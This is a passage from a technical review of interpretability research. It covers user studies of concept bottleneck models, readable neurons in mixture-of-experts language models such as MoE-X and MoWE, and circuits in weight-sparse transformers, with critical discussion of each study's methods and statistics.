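The 104 blackjack players were mostly university staff and students. A concept bottleneck model identified concepts from images of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy, since even a good move can lose. Half the players used a model with 98.9% accuracy on test images, and the other half used one with 81.3%. Each model had four groups of 13 players. The first group saw only the recommendation,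 the second also saw the concepts, and the third could also change them. The fourth could change the concepts and also saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image.

With the more accurate model, players made 84.6% of their moves correctly when they saw only the recommendation and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the groups that saw fixed concepts did significantly better than those that saw only a recommendation (p = 0.042). This was a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement, and a two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value. Still, the result is more direct evidence that concepts help more than the label alone than either of Bogani and colleagues' experiments provides without exclusions.

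Interventions did not bring a significant further improvement. Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so. In the group with the less accurate model and no saliency maps, those who intervened made 84.3% of their moves correctly, against 75.7% for the rest. This again compares people who chose to intervene with people who did not, within a group of only 13.

Even the best group of players using the more accurate model scored 91.0%, below the model's own 98.9% on test images. Some groups using the less accurate model did exceed its 81.3%, so people had more room to improve on the weaker model's advice.

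Bogani and colleagues object that no group played without help throughout. Players made 74.4% of moves correctly in their first game, which was unaided, but practice could also have improved their later games. Another objection is that players changed the concepts with sliders, although a concept such as "the dealer's card is a 10" is either true or false. A slider set halfway has no clear meaning for the player, even if the model can use the number.

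In the dermatology experiment, 12 doctors, including consultants and trainees, each classified ten images as either malignant melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, including clinical terms such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 70% of these images correctly, and the doctors using it classified 78.3% correctly. But all the doctors had a model whose concepts they could change. Without an unaided group for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether the model made their diagnoses better or worse. It also had no group that saw only the model's predicted label and no group with fixed concepts, so it cannot show what either the concepts or the doctors' changes to them contributed.

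Seven of the 12 doctors intervened. Their accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other five. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts. Simulations by Verghese and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that correcting only some concepts can make predictions worse.

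Furby and colleagues also argue that interventions helped the doctors trust the model by the right amount. The model's diagnosis was right 70% of the time. Doctors agreed with it 81.8% of the time when they did not intervene. When they did intervene, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which is closer to 70%. But these rates do not show whether doctors agreed with the model in the cases where it was right. Doctors may also have intervened because they already disagreed with the diagnosis, in which case the interventions did not cause the lower agreement.

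### Explanations as lessons

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested whether concept explanations can teach people to play a game. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert computer player, and then played three more without help. Some participants saw a reason for each of the expert's moves, such as playing a column in Connect 4 because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". The researchers measured how much each person's score improved.

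The 75 Connect 4 players were in five groups of 15. Those who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information about the moves, those who saw only the next move, and those who saw the expert's numerical value for each move. Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, had 105 players in seven groups of 15. Full concept explanations did not help them significantly, perhaps because the game needs many quick actions and the same reasons apply to most of them. People improved significantly more when the explanations included only the most urgent reasons and combined repeated actions into one instruction.

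Bogani and colleagues point out that this experiment tested teaching rather than decision support, because participants had no help when they were scored. Participants also could not change the concepts. Das and colleagues did include a group without explanations, which makes the improvement in Connect 4 easier to interpret than the blackjack players' improvement after their first game.

In this experiment, a separate network matched each of the expert's moves to a concept describing what the move achieved. The expert did not choose its moves through those concepts, so it was not a concept bottleneck model. A player can learn from "this blocks your opponent" if it is true of the board, even if the expert chose the move for another reason. Better play is therefore not evidence that the explanation was faithful to the expert's calculation.

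### Evidence from clinicians

Few studies have tested whether concept bottleneck models improve the decisions of expert users. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only six used concept-based explanations, and only two of those used concept bottleneck models. The review doesn't list either of these two among the 36 studies that assessed clinical decisions or diagnostic accuracy. In one of them, which involved 46 clinicians and pregnancy ultrasound images, clinicians found the explanations useful in 72.4% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure whether their diagnoses improved.

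Across all types of explanation, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reported an improvement. But many of these compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the prediction alone may have caused the improvement. One study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans separated the two effects. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, and Bogani and colleagues found much the same when they added concepts to a label. In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing predictions with heatmaps.

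Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations helped clinicians use a fallible model more safely. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because its answer was wrong. The study with mixed results used a prototype network, whose explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

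Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because about two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Larger groups would help, but the dermatology experiment shows that they are not enough. To tell whether the concepts improved diagnosis, researchers also need to include clinicians who work unaided and clinicians who see only the label.

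## Mixture-of-experts language models with readable neurons

InterpretCC has one gate for the whole model, so a short list shows which experts contributed to a prediction. A mixture-of-experts language model has a gate at every layer, and each gate chooses experts for every token, which is a word or part of a word. If two of eight experts run at each of 12 layers, a single token passes through 24 experts, and a text of 500 tokens requires 12,000 expert runs. The experts have no names, and after the first layer they receive numbers that earlier layers have mixed. A complete record of the gates' choices would be accurate, but nobody could learn from it why the model predicted one word rather than another.

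Researchers have therefore looked for meaning inside the experts. Each expert is a small network that turns the token's current representation into hidden values, called neurons. It uses these to calculate an update, which the model adds to the representation. In ordinary language models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable thing, such as a currency symbol before a number. If most neurons were monosemantic, people could read part of an explanation directly from the active ones.

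### Why sparse experts might separate features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may need to represent far more features of text than it has neurons. Most features are absent from any given text, so several can share a neuron without much harm. For example, one neuron could respond to both legal citations and cake recipes, because the two rarely appear together. In a mixture of experts, a feature shares neurons only with other features that the gate sends to the same expert. An idle expert also needs almost no computation, so the model can have separate neurons for rare features.

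Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on small networks that compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. If a network represents a feature, the weights for that feature have a squared length of about 1, and if it ignores the feature, about 0. For a network with weights W and m hidden values, this gives

features per dimension = (sum of the squared weights in W) / m

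More than one feature per dimension means that features must share hidden values. The main comparison used 100 features and 20 hidden values, which either all belonged to one dense network (a network without experts) or were split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately than the mixtures at every setting, though its lead shrank as they gained experts.

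Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduced sharing to network sparsity, which they define as a low ratio of active to total experts. But this ratio stayed between a fifth and a quarter in all three mixtures, while the experts became smaller. They also found less sharing in the mixtures in even smaller experiments, which did vary the ratio by using one active expert out of one, two or three. The researchers call a feature monosemantic if it has its own direction among the hidden values, even if that direction runs across several neurons, so the individual neurons could still be hard to read.

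The experts in these networks specialized only partly. Across 100 mixtures with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts kept no feature separate from the others, and 387 kept exactly one. When that feature was the only one active in the input, the expert's share of use rose from about 10% to 67%.

### MoE-X as one wide, sparse layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a language model called MoE-X to have more readable neurons. They had found in ordinary networks that wider layers made neurons easier to interpret, and that having fewer neurons active at once usually did too. A mixture of experts provides both, because it is equivalent to one very wide layer with most of its neurons switched off. If expert j has neuron values z_j, output weights W_j and gate weight ω_j, then

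output = sum over j of ω_j · W_j z_j = W z

where W places all the experts' output weights side by side, and z lists all their neurons, each multiplied by its expert's gate weight. Suppose three experts have two neurons each and gate weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the first expert's neurons are 2 and 0 and the second's are 1 and 3, the wide layer has the values 1.4, 0, 0.3, 0.9, 0 and 0. In the main chess experiments, MoE-X has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and runs two at a time, so at most 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons can be active.

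In an ordinary mixture, nearly all the neurons of a chosen expert are active. MoE-X applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and this reduced the average number of active neurons from nearly all 4,096 to about 313. A new gate reduced it further, to about 166, by choosing the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. Computing every expert's neurons to count them would defeat the purpose of a gate, so MoE-X estimates the number instead:

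expected active neurons = D · Φ(μ / σ)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their values before ReLU, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with a ratio μ/σ of −1 would have about 325 active neurons and one with a ratio of −1.5 would have about 137, so the gate ranks the second expert higher. The estimate assumes that an expert's weights follow a normal distribution, but in tests the gate's scores closely tracked the actual counts.

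Unusually, this gate follows a rule that is easy to state. It chooses the expert that would use the fewest neurons. But that rule doesn't refer to the text, so any readable explanation still has to come from the neurons.

### Neurons that track a chessboard

Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on written records of chess games, because the position of every piece is known after each move. The models learned only to predict the next character. The researchers then checked whether single neurons indicated facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

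Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for detecting each fact, averaged over all facts. F1 combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the combined neurons that are correct at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact.

| Model | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
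|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense network with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X predicted moves about as well as the other models and had the best scores for neuron readability. Most of its gain in reconstruction over the ordinary mixture-of-experts model came from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score to 0.829 without the new gate. But ReLU lowered both readability scores in the dense network, so sparse activation does not always help.

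Training also mattered a great deal. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense network. When trained from scratch instead, its reconstruction score was only 0.657, below the 0.674 of a dense network that had trained for longer. Coverage is also a weak comparison because it uses the best neuron for each fact, and the mixtures have four times as many neurons available.

Monet, which Park, Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the idea of many specialized experts much further, with 262,144 tiny experts at each layer. Storing each one separately would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two parts and stores 512 versions of each part (512 × 512 = 262,144). Its designers wanted experts narrow enough that switching some off would remove a particular capability without damaging the rest of the model.

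In the chess test, both versions of Monet scored below the dense network on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shared parts are the cause. If the gate gives high scores to the pairs A1–B1 and A2–B2, then A1–B2 and A2–B1 will tend to score highly too, whether or not they are relevant, so the experts cannot specialize independently. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from the designers of a competing model and covers only chess. If Monet was trained from scratch, it would be fairer to compare its score with the 0.657 that MoE-X reached when also trained from scratch.

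### MoE-X on ordinary text

For text, Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and GPT-2-style models on the same web pages. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as, roughly, a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

They also fitted a sparse autoencoder to the small GPT-2. This is a separate network that translates a trained model's internal values into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use this post-hoc method because the features are often easier to name than the model's own neurons.

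| Model | Parameters used per token | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.8 | 32.7 | 49.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-2 small with autoencoder | – | 31.6 | 38.2 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary mixture, small | 180 million | 18.4 | 27.6 | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.4 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.2 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
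| Ordinary mixture, medium | 555 million | 15.4 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.8 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 35.2 |

MoE-X beat GPT-2 on every test, but it used about 50% more parameters per token and had many more in total, so the ordinary mixture-of-experts model is a better comparison. The small MoE-X did worse than the ordinary model on three of the four tests, and the medium MoE-X did worse on two, mostly by small amounts.

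The second row gives GPT-2's perplexity when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original values. Perplexity on OpenWebText rises from 22.8 to 31.6 because the autoencoder leaves out some information. MoE-X has no such loss, because its neurons are part of the computation. Its neuron values are therefore faithful by construction, but people would read descriptions of the neurons written by another language model.

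To get the descriptions, the researchers gave 20 passages that activated a neuron to Llama 3.1 70B and asked what the passages had in common. The same model then used the description to classify 200 new passages, 100 that activated the neuron and 100 that did not. The score is the share it classified correctly. If it correctly classified 80 of the activating passages and 90 of the others, the score would be (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%.

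The small MoE-X roughly matched the autoencoder's features across 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, and the medium one did better. But the autoencoder was trained on the small GPT-2, so some of the medium model's advantage may come from its size. Nearly all of the 15 examples in the paper's longest list concern the form of the text, such as hyphenated words, dots in abbreviations and dates in figures. Neurons like these are easy to describe but would rarely explain why a model answered a question as it did.

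### What experts do in ordinary mixtures

Most mixture-of-experts language models were not designed to be readable, but they may have readable neurons anyway. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for such neurons in 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of code, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a few neurons whether a token has the concept. They chose the neurons whose average values differed most between tokens with and without the concept. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with 64, the model has a neuron that represents the concept on its own.

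One neuron was often enough in the mixture-of-experts models but seldom in the dense networks. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than OLMo, a related dense model that uses seven billion. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts per token, and its neurons were less readable than those of a Qwen3 model that runs about a sixteenth.

However, the method favours mixtures in two ways. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense network but the best expert in any layer of a mixture, which gives the mixture many more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the gate had sent to it. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the gate has already done some of the sorting, which can change the score even if the neurons are no better. For example, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present has an F1 of 0.67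 on a balanced set of tokens, but 0.95 if 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept.

Herbst and colleagues agree with Chaudhari and colleagues that features overlap less in mixtures than in dense networks, and less still when a smaller fraction of the experts runs. Their agreement is more convincing because their methods have different weaknesses. Chaudhari and colleagues knew the true features but used tiny networks, while Herbst and colleagues studied real language models but had to choose the concepts themselves.

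Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts instead of neurons. They found the passages in which an expert made its largest updates and asked Gemini 3 Flash to write a one-sentence label. The same model then used the label to distinguish ten new passages that activated the expert from ten that activated other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. The researchers conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual tokens. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes chemical and biological word endings.

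They checked labels from 30 OLMoE experts with new sentences. For an expert labelled as completing common phrases, a test sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should promote "room" after "the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight may show little more than that the gate selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the gate left the expert out 80% of the time, but an average expert would be left out for 87.5% of tokens anyway. The evidence for the labels is therefore how much more often the gate selected an expert on its own sentences than on those written for others.

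The researchers also grouped the model's vocabulary by meaning and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed much more with 5,000 narrow groups than with ten broad ones. Narrower groups tend to increase this measure, because an expert that promotes "bee" and one that promotes "ant" look identical if both words count as biology. The results are therefore stronger evidence that experts don't specialize in subjects than that they specialize in tasks.

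### Experts with assigned roles

Designers can also assign experts their roles before training. Kim and colleagues studied classifiers built this way for several kinds of data. Although these aren't language models, they can be used to test whether a named role makes an explanation faithful. One task was to classify app screens from a screenshot and a diagram of the layout. During training, the researchers replaced one of these inputs with noise. The screenshot expert's answer was supposed to change when the screenshot was replaced and stay the same when the layout diagram was replaced.

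The table compares results with and without the roles, and with and without the penalty that separates the experts' internal representations. The scores measure how much better the explanation's top-ranked features do than random ones on comprehensiveness (removing them) and sufficiency (keeping only them). Higher scores are better.

| Training | Removing top features | Keeping only top features |
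|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Separation only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and separation | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone did not improve either score. Combining roles with separation gave the best scores, but they varied widely over three training runs, with standard deviations of 11.4 and 10.4. The researchers had also chosen the penalty's strength partly by the removal score on validation data, which gave models with the penalty an advantage over those without it. A standard mixture without roles also improved with the penalty, from 20.2 to 29.0 on removal.

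In artificial data, where the right role for each task was known, the gate should have given most weight to the expert with that role. An equal split among the four experts would give each one 25%. With roles alone, the right expert got between 16% and 31%, depending on the task. Separation raised this to between 27% and 42%, so the other experts together still got most of the weight.

### Mixture of Wide Experts

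A penalty only encourages experts to differ. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, instead fix where each expert can write its results. In an ordinary mixture, every active expert changes all the numbers in the token's representation, and the model adds their changes together. In a Mixture of Wide Experts, or MoWE, each expert reads the whole representation but can change only its own part of it:

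update_e = α_e · u_e(x) if the gate chooses expert e, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the representation, u_e(x) is the expert's output and α_e is its gate weight. The main model has 19 layers, and each layer has 768 experts, one for each of the 768 numbers in the representation. Two experts in the same layer can therefore never write to the same number, although later layers can still mix their results. Each expert uses eight neurons to calculate its number, and the gate chooses 38 experts per token.

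In an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, the gates of both an ordinary mixture and MoWE learned to choose experts according to the cause. This separation largely survived in MoWE's output, but most numbers in the ordinary mixture's output reflected several causes.

On science and code data, MoWE's perplexity was about 11.2, compared with 11.6 for a dense network with the same computation per token and 9.2 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model (calculated from the reported losses). The ordinary model had a third more parameters than MoWE and used 3% more computation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that restricting where experts write reduces accuracy.

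To measure readability, GPT-5.6 Luna described each number in the update from the 20 passages in which it was largest. It then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20 passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers also had it rate each set of passages against a description written for a different number. If r is the score with the right description and q the score with the wrong one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

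specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

| Values described | Right description | Wrong description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| MoWE after a random rotation | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| Autoencoder on the dense network | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Autoencoder on MoWE | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

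The correction changes the ranking. With the right descriptions, the ordinary mixture scores higher than MoWE, but it also scores 0.495 with the wrong ones, so most of its score does not depend on having the right description. The random rotation keeps all the information in MoWE's updates but spreads it over new combinations of the 768 numbers. Specificity fell after the rotation, so MoWE's own numbers are more readable than arbitrary combinations of them. The ordinary mixture's numbers were no more readable than the rotated versions.

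This result is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that mixtures were more readable than dense networks. Herbst and colleagues examined the neurons inside each expert, while Mankash and colleagues examined the updates after the model had added the experts' outputs together. An ordinary mixture could have readable neurons and still combine their outputs into unreadable updates.

Mankash and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions matched the numbers' effects. After "A right angle is 90", MoWE predicted "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. They picked four active numbers with descriptions such as "measurement numbers" and set them to zero. This lowered the score for "degrees" far more than removing random groups of four did, but the probability fell only to 0.670. Another 718 numbers were active, so a user who read just those four descriptions would have learned about a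 small part of the calculation.

In another test, the researchers stored seven values from a partial refusal and added them whenever a detector flagged a request about building a bomb. The next token became "not", the start of a refusal, for 99 of 100 such requests. The same method produced no new refusals in the dense network. But the researchers chose the seven values by size, not by description, so the result is not evidence that the descriptions are right.

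### What automated interpretation scores leave out

These scores automate forward simulation for one neuron or expert at a time, with a language model in place of the participant. Researchers can use them to check thousands of descriptions, which would take people far too long. But in all three studies, the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, and it may interpret its own wording differently than a person would. CBX-Bench did compare its AI judges with people, while Mankash and colleagues leave broader human evaluation to future work.

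A score also depends on which passages the judge has to reject. Suppose a neuron responds only to closing brackets in LaTeX, and its description is "LaTeX formulas". If the other passages are ordinary prose, the judge will sort the passages almost perfectly, even though the description is too broad. The passages for comparison should therefore include LaTeX without closing brackets. Mankash and colleagues' ratings have a different weakness. They use only passages in which a number is especially large, so a description could fit all of these and be wrong about the many passages in which the number is smaller but still affects the prediction.

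Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active leaves out its effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues warn against trusting the labels given to experts too much and recommend checking them by switching the experts off.

People would also have to combine the descriptions. MoWE has 722 active numbers for each token, and participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study had trouble checking even 32 concepts in a photograph. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's next word from the descriptions of its active neurons, would test understandability directly.

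## Language models with mostly zero weights

A mixture-of-experts language model limits how many neurons are active for each token. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does the same without experts by allowing only eight active neurons per layer. But an active neuron usually still connects to hundreds of other values, which makes its effect hard to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. They trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, whereas nearly all weights in a dense model are non-zero. A zero weight is the same as no connection, so each neuron in these sparse models can read and write only a few of the numbers in a token's representation, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many numbers.

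### Training and pruning

The models learned to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the method keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and only two can be kept, the method keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A removed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number kept, until about 1 in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models.

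Even such a model is too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A circuit's nodes are very small parts, such as one neuron or one number that a layer takes as input, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them.

A pruning program finds a circuit by learning an on-off switch for every node. It minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. The program searches for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

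### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The published circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the model has read `print('hello` and must now close the string.

First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quote. One detects quotes and is positive for both single and double quotes. The other classifies them and is positive for double quotes but negative for single ones. Suppose their values here are 1 and −1.

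Next, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the latest one. It multiplies a number from the latest token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key, and attends most to the tokens with the highest products. In this circuit, the query is practically constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening quote. If that token scores 5 and ten others score 0, its share of the attention is

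e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) = 0.94

The head copies the classifier's value from there, which gives 0.94 × (−1) = −0.94. A negative result favours a single quote. If the string opened with a double quote, the result would be +0.94 and the model would close it with a double quote.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following connections, without choosing a task first. They doubt this would work for their other two worked examples, whose parts have many more connections.

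One of these circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head uses a high average to detect a nested list. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly close two. But if the list grew to 40 tokens with no new brackets, the average would fall to 0.05, and we would expect the model to close only one by mistake.

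The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is good evidence that the circuit is faithful, because the researchers used it to predict how the whole model would fail on new inputs.

### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with similar loss on the training data. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent, because ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one.

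Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with models trained on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage is therefore not only a result of counting edges, but it may depend on the task.

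Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, and the model could still do the task. To test necessity, they replaced only the nodes in the circuit, and performance fell sharply. These tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, but remove parts of the model instead of parts of the input. The necessity result is more informative because the pruning program searches specifically for sufficient circuits.

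Circuit size is a stand-in for understandability. A program can compute it for many models and tasks, and a person can understand a circuit with nine connections more easily than one with nine thousand. However, the number of connections doesn't show whether each node has a clear meaning. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so a user who knows only whether they are on will misread them.

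The researchers picked only three simple-looking circuits to interpret, and spent about a day on each. They did not test whether other people could use a circuit to predict the model's output.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can be small, readable and sufficient but still misrepresent how the model works. Drori first pruned a model for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, which needed about ten nodes. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The model had never learned this nonsense task, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability above 95%. Removing the right combination of parts can evidently create behaviour that the complete model does not have.

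Pruning can also change a node's role. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names after pruning but positive for male names in the complete model. A label based on the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what the node does in the complete model.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model using examples in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The complete model gave it 81% on average, so the model must have worked differently from those circuits.

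Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits than average values did. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. The results are therefore a reason to distrust circuit size as a target, but they do not show that the string circuit is wrong. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training.

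Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a node's value with its average is an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts, and swaps values that are equivalent according to the explanation.

### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues plotted capability, measured by loss on the training data, against interpretability, measured by average circuit size, for models with different numbers of total and non-zero weights. When the total is fixed, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, so a designer can choose a balance between the two but cannot improve both at once.

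With the same number of non-zero weights, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Widening the model leaves fewer non-zero weights per neuron. For example, 10 million non-zero weights average 500 per neuron across 20,000 neurons, but only 100 across 100,000. A wider model also has more possible connections from which training can select.

The frontier has been measured only for small models. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More training data did not generally help, since it lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

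### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to use. Modern chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software could make sparse models more efficient, but expect that they will never match dense ones. They therefore do not propose training the most capable language models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to pretrain an interpretable model a downside of the method, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

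Researchers can also use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its internal values and the dense model's before every layer. Training rewards both accurate translations and outputs that match the dense model's when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

They tested this on two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, they found a value that tracked the type of quote. They gave the models a string with a double quote, moved this value towards its level for a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

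A bridge makes the sparse model a post-hoc explanation of the dense one. The quote test shows that people can use the sparse model to find and change information in the dense one. It does not show that both models process this information through the same circuit. The researchers also chose both examples by hand.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when a single weight matters across all kinds of training text. They set the weight to zero and found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify those tokens, such as one that picks out the words "import" and "from".

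Two checks measure how well a description fits. Let L be the model's normal loss and L_off its loss without the weight. L_in is the loss when the weight works only where the description applies, and L_out is the loss when it works only elsewhere. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L) / (L_off − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L) / (L_off − L)

Suppose the four losses are 2.000, 2.010, 2.001 and 2.009. Recovery is then 0.9 and inverse is 0.1, so nearly all of the weight's effect occurs where the description applies. A weight counts as explained if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25.

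These checks are less independent than they look. If the weight's effects on different tokens add up, recovery and inverse always sum to 1, and in the published examples they roughly do. A description that covers every token also passes both checks, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim separately require that a description apply to at most half of all tokens.

The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights with a successful description. The last column is the strictest because the description must work reliably across ten new samples of text.

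| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract's figures for the sparse models, 12% to 31%, do not match the strict results. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The evidence that sparse models have more explainable weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

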